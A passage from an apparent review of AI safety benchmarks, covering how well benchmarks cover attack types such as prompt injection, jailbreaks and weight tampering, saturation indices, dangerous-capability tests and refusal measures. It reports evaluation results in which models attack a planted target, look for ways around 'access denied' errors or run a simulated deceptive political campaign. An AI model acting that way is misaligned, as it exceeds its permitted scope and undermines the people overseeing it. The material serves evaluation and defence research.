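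Separate private testing also makes public benchmarks worse. A company that tries a benchmark and drops it has learned something about the benchmark's faults. If the company doesn't share this, the benchmark's developers don't know what to fix or whether anyone would notice the fix.

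## How much of the threat space the benchmarks cover

Coverage is the share of a stated list that a benchmark tests, so it cannot be measured without a list and depends on which list is chosen. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) describes a test of whether language models refuse harmful requests. Its software monitors 16 official sources for new rules about AI and proposes new risks to test, which has lengthened the benchmark's list from 314 risks to 335. The benchmark has prompts for all 335, so it covers its own list completely. But each prompt is either a plain request or the same request after an appeal to authority, so the benchmark would cover very little of a list of attack methods.

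Many designers never list the threats their benchmarks should cover. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops shared benchmarks, objects to jailbreak tests whose designers don't give a principled reason for their choice of attacks, because outside auditors then can't check claims of coverage. Similarly, designers of agent tests typically start from documented attacks rather than from the security properties an agent should preserve, according to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026).

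### A grid of targets and techniques

In an audit from May 2026, researchers compiled a list of attacks from the literature and checked six public benchmarks against it. They took 932 papers from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, and used a language model to extract every named attack on language models in use, leaving out attacks on training such as data poisoning. They merged the resulting 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks, then sorted nearly all of these into a list of 507 attack types. The list includes 106 types that appear in none of the papers, which the researchers added from other documentation of threats.

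The merging was necessary because researchers name attacks inconsistently. GCG, the automated jailbreak published with AdvBench, appears under 29 names across 376 papers. Inconsistent names make old attacks look new, and readers can't tell from the titles of two papers whether they study the same attack. A benchmark may also include fewer distinct attacks than it lists by name.

The auditors placed the attack types on a grid with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets, based on STRIDE, a standard threat checklist in software security. They are harmful output, control of the model's tools, confidential information, and disruption of the service. An attack that gets a model to write malicious code belongs in the first row, but one that gets it to run the code belongs in the second.

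The columns are techniques, grouped by the defence that would stop them:

- Plain instructions override the instructions the model should have followed.
- Persuasion uses social manipulation, such as role-play.
- Disguise hides the request, for example in a code.
- Other media carry the request in a picture or a sound.
- Planted content is outside material that the model mistakes for instructions, as in prompt injection.
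- Attacks on model internals interfere with or probe the model's workings instead of relying on what the prompt says.

The auditors placed each benchmark by listing the attack methods it runs, matching each method to an attack type, and looking up that type's cell. They counted a cell as fully covered if the benchmark had at least five methods there or a dedicated set of tests, and as partly covered if it had one to four methods. The table shows the results for their three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent, and AgentDojo. The last two test prompt injection against agents. "Empty" marks cells with no attack types in the auditors' list.

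| Target | Plain instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Other media | Planted content | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | None (empty) | None |
| Control of tools | None | None | None | None | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | None (empty) |
| Confidential information | None | None | None | None (empty) | InjecAgent, AgentDojo (empty) | None |
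| Disrupted service | None | None | None | None (empty) | None | None |

The three benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells, 2 of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares no cell with either. The auditors also mapped three jailbreak tests, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which added no new cells.

Of the 18 cells that no benchmark covers, nine are in the row for disrupted service or the column for model internals. In eight others, the attacker seizes tools or extracts information by some means other than planted content. In the last, the attacker uses planted content to obtain harmful text.

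Attacks in the categories that benchmarks don't cover can be very effective. One made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. On AdvBench's requests, an attack on model internals succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 69% for GCG. Benchmark designers need more than extra prompts to cover these categories. A test of service disruption has to record tokens, delay and cost, and many attacks on internals require access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

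To check the auditors' sorting, two experts reviewed 200 classifications and judged 92% correct. When a second language model re-sorted 200 attacks, it chose the same target for 94.5% of them, the same cell for 80.5% and the same attack type for only 63%. The collection of papers is clearly incomplete, since it held only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers that an independent survey cited. However, the list already included the techniques in the other 18.

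The auditors mapped benchmarks to cells by reading documentation. None of these checks covers that mapping, which determines the main result. This is a fairly small concern, since the six benchmarks are public and anyone can repeat the mapping.

### How the answer depends on the unit

A coverage figure also depends on how much each part of the list counts. Let $c_k$ be 1 if some benchmark touches cell $k$ and 0 if none does, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that cell. Then

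$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

If every cell has the same weight, coverage is 6/24, or 25%. If each cell is weighted by the number of attack types in it, coverage is 409/507, or 81%. When targets and techniques are counted separately, the benchmarks cover three of the four targets and five of the six techniques.

The 81% figure is so high because about three-quarters of the attack types are meant to produce harmful output, which is also where HarmBench is strongest. The auditors prefer to count cells, because the number of types in a cell partly reflects how much attention researchers have paid to it. That seems reasonable, since a company worried about attacks that run up its computing bill gains nothing from another jailbreak test. But weighting cells equally doesn't measure importance either. The audit doesn't show that disrupting a service through pictures matters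 as much as jailbreaking a model by persuasion, and neither weighting accounts for how often an attack happens or how much damage it does.

The 81% is also misleading because a benchmark can touch a cell without testing every attack type in it. HarmBench runs 18 attack methods, which would cover less than 4% of the 507 attack types even if each method were a separate type. The types are often broad, and 60 of them each include at least ten distinct techniques.

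A figure near 4% would be acceptable if the attacks in a cell tended to succeed or fail together, because results on a few would then indicate results on the rest. They might, because each column of the grid corresponds to a defence that would stop every attack in it if the defence worked perfectly. But real defences are imperfect, and a model that detects an attack disguised one way may miss one disguised another way. A benchmark designer who relies on a few attacks per cell therefore needs evidence that they represent the others.

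The auditors count InjecAgent and AgentDojo as covering the theft of information through planted content, one of the six covered cells, but their table has no attack types in that cell. They attribute this to a gap in their collection of papers. The sorting rules probably contributed too, because the agent benchmarks' attacks didn't match individual named types and the auditors placed them directly by goal and mechanism. Excluding all five empty cells leaves 5 of 19 covered, or 26%, so the headline figure hardly changes. But the list of 507 known attack types is evidently incomplete, since InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases for stealing data.

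### Benchmarks the audit left out

All six benchmarks date from 2023 or 2024 and only two involve agents, so they may not reflect current coverage. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogue 40 agent benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026. (This is a different team from the one that interviewed benchmark developers.) They sort the benchmarks under ten risks, nine of which have at least three benchmarks devoted to them. For example, nine benchmarks are devoted to interactions between agents and seven to tampering with an agent's memory.

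Adding newer and broader benchmarks would fill some of the grid. AgentHarm, in which the user openly asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks, belongs under control of tools by plain instructions. SafeRAG's denial-of-service test, which uses planted documents, belongs in the row for disrupted service.

The audit also left out *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026), which tests nine kinds of ordinary request that lead models to write far too much, such as a demand for 1,250 numbered riddles. It allows each of nine models up to 5,000 tokens per answer and records how many answers reach 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. The auditors cite it as evidence that such attacks succeed but don't count it as a benchmark. It would partly fill the cell for disrupting a service by plain instructions. The auditors think a proper test there should also cover attacks that make answers worse and attacks that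 exploit safeguards.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the best candidate for covering model internals. It tests 21 models with downloadable weights against nine kinds of tampering. Eight retrain the model, which puts them outside the audit's scope. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while the model runs, so TamperBench would partly cover one cell.

The results suggest that altering a model is an important threat outside the audit's scope. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. All 21 models scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. A good jailbreak score for the original model is therefore little comfort once an attacker can download and alter it. Developers seldom test for this, and *Open Technical Problems in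 Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model for which adversarial retraining tests are known to have been reported before release.

Under a rough application of the auditors' rules, these four benchmarks would raise coverage from 6 cells to 10, or 42% of the grid. The row for disrupted service and the column for model internals would no longer be blank, though each of the four new cells would have only one benchmark. The auditors' claim that both the row and the column lack any standard test is therefore true of the six benchmarks they examined, but too strong for the whole field if "standard" means a published, fixed procedure. If it means a test that most researchers share, the claim is probably still true, because the benchmark suites overlap so little.

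A larger collection of benchmarks also looks incomplete when measured against a different list. Li and colleagues found no benchmark devoted mainly to robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves consistently when the same situation is worded differently. They also found none testing whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses a long conversation to save space. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) scores ten agent benchmarks on eight properties of a well-run platform, and six of the properties, including the time it takes to recover from an attack, have no coverage.

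Measured coverage also depends on which benchmarks are counted. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), none of ten agent-security benchmarks tests threats that carry over between sessions or lie dormant. The 40 in the larger catalogue include AgentLAB, which has 644 test cases for long-running attacks, some of them on memory, so at least part of that gap has probably closed. People also tend to draw up new lists of threats because they think existing tests miss something, so it isn't surprising that they find gaps.

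### Known risks and single messages

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks by how well people already knew and understood the risk being tested, rather than by type of attack. Of these, 170 (81%) test for documented risks using fixed triggers, such as a set list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new instances of a familiar risk, for example by automatically varying the prompts. Five test for problems that are well understood in other areas of machine learning but that safety testers tend to overlook, such as how a model behaves in conditions unlike its training data. The last two revealed behaviour nobody had anticipated, including herding among interacting models.

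The reviewers see this as a serious imbalance, but some of it is inherent in benchmarks. Fixed cases make results comparable, and it is hard to design a test for a risk nobody has thought of, so the count of two in the last class isn't alarming. The 33 in the second class matter more, because they show that designers can use a fixed search procedure instead of fixed prompts, though most don't. The count of five is harder to excuse, since the relevant knowledge already exists.

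Yu and colleagues also found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks, or 68%, rely on single-turn exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and scores one reply. The audit's grid does not show this gap because it puts persuasion in one message and persuasion over twenty messages in the same cell. Cisco's tests showed that attacks over several turns can be very effective. Designers could at least warn readers about such omissions, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

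### Languages

The audit's grid also leaves out language, and the audit covers only papers in English. Most safety datasets are in English too. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78.5% of the datasets in the collection by Röttger and colleagues are entirely in English. Its own review of 43 papers on other languages found 111 languages, with very uneven coverage. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. Only 30% of the datasets explicitly include adversarial examples, so many languages may have a test of toxic content but no test of attacks.

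The usual argument for testing more languages is that safety training works less well outside English. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, but that figure is badly out of date for the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tested 13 models from 2025 and 2026 on MultiJail, an older set of jailbreak prompts in ten languages. For every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, results in languages with little training data were within 1% of results in languages with plenty. MultiJail has been public for years, so developers may have trained against similar prompts, and newer prompts might show a larger gap.

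*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations with the same prompts and found that the safety guardrails of 22 failed most often in English. Across the Grok configurations, jailbreaks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The paper found that poor comprehension of the other languages explained very little of Grok's difference. But 20 of the 22 configurations were Grok or DeepSeek models, each run at four settings, so those 20 represent only about five separate models.

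Other recent tests still find more unsafe responses in languages other than English, mostly from smaller or open models. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 HarmBench requests in English but 35 to 375 translated requests in five other languages, or 9.3%. The 95% upper limit for the English rate is about 4%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the exact rates are doubtful because one program translated the requests and another judged the responses. *RedVox* (2026) reports that speech models gave unsafe responses to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of requests in other languages, a gap that comes largely from open models.

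*AIR-BENCH Live* tests 14 models in English and in a mixture of English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Two had perfect scores because filters blocked every prompt before it reached them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other 12 scored an average of 0.03 lower on the mixture than in English. Since a quarter of the mixture is English, the drop for the other three languages is about 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.12 lower on the mixture, while both DeepSeek models scored slightly higher. All four languages have plenty of training data, so these results can't show how models score in languages with much less, such as Swahili or Nyanja.

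Average rates can also hide disagreement about individual requests. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and reports only 12.8% agreement across languages on identical prompts. If agreement means that all 12 verdicts had to match, fairly small inconsistencies could produce this figure. For example, if 12 independent verdicts each had an 84% chance of being the usual one, all 12 would be the usual one only about 12% of the time. Some of the disagreement also came from models refusing harmless requests, which is a fault but not a dangerous one.

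English-only testing is a smaller gap for the leading chatbots than it was in 2023, but it is still a real one for many open models and for speech. The difference between English scores and scores in other languages varies so much in size and direction from model to model that no standard adjustment can correct for it, so testers have to run the test in the languages that the model's users speak.

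## When a benchmark stops telling models apart

Even a benchmark that covers an important threat is useless for comparing models if they all get nearly the same score. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), tests meant to stay challenging for years reach this point in months.

### Why scores bunch together

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are also near the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are close but well below that ceiling, they call it stagnation. For example, five models might all be stuck at 40% because none of them can do the harder tasks. A new kind of model could spread the scores out again because, unlike on a saturated benchmark, there is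 still plenty of room for them to rise.

The highest score a model can realistically reach on a benchmark can be far below 100%. On HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, scores rose only from 56.5 for GPT-5.5 to 58.3 for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI believes the test is approaching the point where remaining differences are noise. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test built around clinicians' work, the same two models scored 51.8 and 64.7. The models had probably kept improving in ways the older test could no longer detect. Faulty test items can also lower this limit. OpenAI found that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, many of the tasks models failed most often had checks that rejected correct solutions.

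A different problem, contamination, occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Akhtar and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with suspicious accuracy. Contamination raises scores but doesn't always bring them closer together. If only one developer's training data contains the questions, its model scores higher than the others, and the benchmark separates models for the wrong reason. On a safety test, a contaminated model might refuse the published prompts without having learned to refuse similar ones. To check for something like this, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it never used to produce training data.

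Scores can also bunch together because the models really have learned the task. Akhtar and colleagues therefore regard saturation as neutral in itself. A tester can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, and needs other evidence, such as results on fresh questions or on a harder version of the test.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the best model with the fifth best. Write $s_1$ and $s_5$ for their scores, as fractions, and $n$ for the number of test items. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far luck alone would typically shift it, is

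$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}.$$

The index $S$ then depends on how large the gap is compared with that error:

$$R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

If the two models tie, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. As the gap grows, $S$ falls towards 0. The researchers call saturation "very high" from 0.9 upwards, "high" from 0.7, "moderate" from 0.3, "low" from 0.01, and "very low" below that.

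This formula divides by $n^{0.5}$ instead of the usual $n$, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had only 20. The researchers chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and under the ordinary formula the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 98% on a 400-item test and the fifth best scores 96%:

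| Items counted | Standard error | $R$ | $S$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the default) | 0.054 | 0.37 | 0.87 | High saturation |
| All 400 | 0.012 | 1.66 | 0.06 | Low saturation |

Even the second verdict doesn't mean the test can separate the two models. The paper treats models as statistically indistinguishable when $R$ is at most 1.96, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, and 1.66 is below that. "High" saturation requires an $R$ below about 0.6, so a benchmark can have "low" saturation while its five leading models are statistically indistinguishable.

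The same thing happens with real data. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The index is 0.92 with the default exponent of 0.5, but would be about 0.14 if all 500 items counted. The default gives the more sensible result here, since few people would say a test on which five models score above 98% has low saturation. However, the exponent is still a compromise with no deeper justification.

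The index also leaves out half of the definition. It measures how tightly the leading models' scores are bunched, but not how close they are to the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, which automatically puts the best model there. LiveBench, a general test with regularly updated questions, gets an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only around 79%. They describe this as stagnation.

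The researchers tested how much their choices affected the results. When they counted every item, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks, from most to least saturated, changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore fairly good for ranking benchmarks, but the number in each category is less reliable.

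### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. Most came from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and the rest from widely cited papers and targeted searches. They rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated, including 14 as very highly saturated. The ordinary formula counts every item, which would raise $R$ wherever there was any gap, so it could rate fewer than 29 benchmarks as highly saturated but not more.

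Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the features together. Age alone made only a modest difference, which was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also treats the age trend as only suggestive.

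The finding about size follows partly from how the index is defined, so it isn't really a discovery about benchmarks. For any given gap between two models, a larger $n$ means a smaller standard error and a lower $S$. Larger tests do separate models better, which is a good reason to make tests larger.

Surprisingly, private test sets showed no clear advantage over public ones, and the researchers advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true share among all private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The advice is still reasonable, because secrecy protects against contamination but can't stop models from getting better at the task.

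Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by crowdworkers. But the crowdworkers' tests were older on average, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the experts.

AIR-Bench, the 2024 predecessor of *AIR-BENCH Live*, is the only one of the 60 benchmarks that clearly measures safety. TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, and RewardBench, which tests models that score other models' answers, are borderline. TruthfulQA's index was 0.55, which is moderate. The list contains no test of jailbreaks, prompt injection or dangerous capabilities. The selection rules probably explain much of this. Most benchmarks had to appear in at least five developers' reports, and all of them needed a reasonably current leaderboard. Developers have few safety tests in common. The study therefore gives safety testers a useful method but almost no evidence about how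 quickly their own benchmarks saturate.

### When models pass tests of dangerous capability

For several years, companies could defend releasing a model by arguing that it couldn't do serious harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets out the premise that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it doesn't show in testing. For example, a model that failed a biology quiz was unlikely to be much help with a biological weapon. This argument works only when scores are low, so it weakens as models improve, regardless of any change in their safeguards.

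Some researchers expected this. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how quickly models were catching up with experts. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its section on correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts who could use the internet. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, predicted that inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it isn't capable of serious harm, would fail over the next year.

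He was largely right about biological weapons. Later in 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people trying to make such weapons, and released it with stronger safeguards. Several companies did the same with new models that year, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. OpenAI still maintained that o3 was below the company's danger threshold, although the model matched or beat the experts on three of four biology tests and OpenAI described the fourth as "reaching saturation". *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a 2025 critique, objects that OpenAI never explained how it had ruled out the danger.

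A capability test can stop supporting the argument that a model knows too little to be dangerous long before the test saturates. Anthropic uses a virology test on which human experts averaged 0.221, and it considers any score at or above that level notable. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. That is far enough below a perfect score that the test may go on separating stronger models from weaker ones for years, but it can no longer help to show that a leading model lacks dangerous knowledge. That argument depends on whether models have passed the danger threshold, and the test's ceiling matters only if it is too close to that threshold.

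Anthropic told a version of Mythos 5.1 without most of its safety training to run a deceptive political campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. The model scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other, well above the 24.0 and 23.5 of Mythos 5. The new scores are in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger tier, in which a model can run such a campaign almost unaided. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated near the threshold and its targets were simulated people.

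Both reasons are fair, but Anthropic handled similar uncertainty differently in biology. It found it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower of its two danger thresholds, so it assumed that the model had. That seems the better rule when a capability test saturates, because a high score is at least weak evidence of danger and an inconclusive test is no evidence of safety.

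Models have also outgrown tests of hacking ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the security challenges in Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* recounts that Anthropic concluded it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in this area. Axios reported in July 2026 that several organisations were building harder replacements, including one by the testing lab Irregular that covers tasks such as breaking into a restricted network. OpenAI has since classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, so it can't argue that this model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm.

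When automated tests saturate, companies fall back on human judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines how Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. That is weak evidence for an important conclusion, because the sample was small and the respondents were assessing their own employer's model.

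Expert opinion can also be noisy. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a chemical or biological attack, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0.

Developers still argue that a model is too weak to help with a dangerous task, but they now make this argument about more demanding tasks. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, citing its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. For known weapons, the company's case rests on filters, access controls and other safeguards. As the case for safety depends more on safeguards, testing them becomes more important.

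### When safeguard tests find almost no failures

Models with good safeguards have low failure rates, so they should score near the maximum on a safeguard test, but models with weak safeguards can also score that high if the test is too easy.

A perfect score also leaves more uncertainty than it appears to. The formula behind the saturation index is no help here, because it gives a standard error of zero when a model scores 100%. A better guide is the 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ from the earlier discussion of repeated attacks. It is the failure rate $p$ at which $n$ independent trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures:

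$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Anthropic's test of election-related misuse, for example, has 300 harmful prompts. Without a system prompt, four recent Claude models gave no harmful response to any of them, so the upper limit on each model's failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. Mythos 5.1 failed once and scored 99.67%. This is weak evidence of decline, because a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 300 would still get a perfect score about 37% of the time.

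The limit of 1% is also optimistic, because the prompts may not be independent. If the 300 prompts were variations on 30 themes, and a model always responded the same way to every variation on a theme, the test would amount to only 30 trials and the upper limit would be about 10%.

In Anthropic's harder version of the election test, a simulated user pursues a harmful aim over several messages. The same five models responded appropriately in 88% to 93% of these conversations, so their near-perfect scores on the single-message version are at least partly due to how easy it is. The harder version doesn't rank the models either, because each score has a margin of error of 4 to 6 percentage points. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, its results look more like stagnation than saturation.

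Small differences near the ceiling can still matter a lot, and failure rates show them much more clearly than success rates do. On OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection through outside material, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would have had a 44% chance of success before and about a 3% chance afterwards.

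Detecting small differences in failure rate takes large tests, however. A tester would need about 4,700 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. Few hand-written safety tests are close to that size. HarmBench, for example, has 510 behaviours.

A near-perfect score on one test may also be a poor guide to performance on another. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override its higher-priority instructions, yet it had an 8.5% chance of failing within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI considers the instruction test saturated and has dropped two older prompt injection tests for the same reason.

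OpenAI's tests of whether agents respect restrictions produced equally varied results. In one, the company gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around a second model that had just blocked one of its actions. But when it met an obstacle such as an "access denied" error, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs. Most of those cases were low-stakes, but someone who had seen only the two results of zero would have expected a much lower rate. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

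Older models' results can help show whether a test was too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the planted-target test more than half the time, so the test can detect the problem, and Astra's zero is good evidence of a real improvement in that situation. Hardly any recent Claude model has failed any part of the single-message election test, so passing it isn't similar evidence of improvement. A tester could also try a version of the model without its safety training. If even that model passed, the test would be too easy to show anything about safeguards. Testers can also make a test harder by using stronger attacks, which a later section discusses.

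Sometimes only part of a benchmark saturates. Some questions in BBQ, the test of social bias, can't be answered from the text given, and four recent Claude models correctly declined to guess on these 98.6% to 100% of the time. When the text did contain the answer, their accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 89.9%. Anthropic reports the two scores separately. Combining them would have made the differences between the models look half as large.

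*EvalSafetyGap* notes that a saturated test can still serve as a coarse filter, even if it can't rank the best models. A sudden drop from 100% to 90% would be an important warning about a new model, and a developer who had stopped running the test would miss it.

Dropping a test also removes a point of comparison with weaker models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MATH-500 or MMLU (a widely used test of general knowledge), the benchmarks on which Indian models do best. The paper notes that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, because a developer might also leave out a test to save money or make its model look better. Readers have even more reason to want to know why a score is missing when the test measures safety.

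## What a safety score measures

A benchmark can separate models clearly and still measure the wrong property. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property the benchmark's designers claim to measure.

Suppose a developer reports that a model scores 96% for safety on self-harm. To get that number, somebody decided that self-harm belongs under safety, wrote prompts about it, had a judge mark each response as safe or unsafe, and averaged the results. Each step replaces something people care about with something easier to measure. If the judge only counted refusals, 96% could be an accurate refusal rate, but a parent could still learn very little from it about how the model would treat a suicidal teenager. Yu and colleagues call such a measure a proxy of a proxy, and their review of 210 safety benchmarks gives some idea of how often each step goes wrong.

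### From a harm to a set of prompts

Of the 210 benchmarks, only 79 (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. AIR-Bench, the 2024 test of whether models refuse harmful requests, is one of the better ones because its designers took their harm categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, so a reader can at least see whose idea of harm the score reflects. But when Yu and colleagues checked AIR-Bench against their own list of 37 good practices, it fully met seven, partly met 15 and missed 15. Any such list reflects its writers' priorities, but some of the missing items are basic, such as confidence intervals.

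Another way to make the definition defensible is to measure less. The safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where context matters a lot. This makes the score easier to interpret, as long as nobody takes "safety index" to mean a measure of safety in general.

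The prompts can also represent the harm poorly. In one item from BBQ, the test of social bias, a doctor mentions two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model must say which has had healthy habits. Yu and colleagues point out that real medical questions look nothing like this. They also cite work in which prompts labeled "violent wrongdoing" fell into quite different groups, such as planning an attack and playing a role in a story. A model might handle one group well and another badly, and an average score for the label would hide the difference.

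Realism also depends on where the test takes place. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for outside researchers, advises against testing through a programming interface if the worry is about a consumer chatbot. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as the section on agents discusses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test.

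### Single messages

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the November paper mentioned earlier, criticises tests built on single prompts and refusal counts. It warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's explanation that people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. A test that used only one message from that conversation would not show whether the model can notice the scam.

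Whether a test uses single messages or several turns can change which model looks safer. In Cisco's comparison of 15 models, attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast without its reasoning mode succeeded 34.1% of the time with single messages and 88.3% over several turns, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate was 64.9% with single messages and 30.9% over several turns.

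Conversation length can't be the whole explanation. An attacker who has several turns can always send the single-turn message and stop, so a skilled one should never do worse with more turns. Nova Micro's lower rate suggests that the two tests also used different attacks or different requests. The multi-turn rates are also rough, because 1,456 conversations across 15 models is only about 97 per model. GPT-5.4's rate of 24.7% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. But the reversal between Grok and Nova Micro is far too large to be noise.

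In its wellbeing guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-message tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. With 100 conversations and a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

### Refusals and over-refusals

Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. A refusal rate can overstate or understate safety in this sense. Someone who asks about the right dose of a drug may have no bad intentions but still be harmed by a wrong answer, and a refusal could send them to a worse source. On suicide, Ryan quotes the paper's view that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure".

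Counting refusals makes sense for the universally condemned harms in the Artificial Analysis index, because a refusal is nearly always the right response. It is a bad measure for biology, computer security or mental health, where Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details. A judge that checks only for refusal would mark some of the best answers in these areas as failures.

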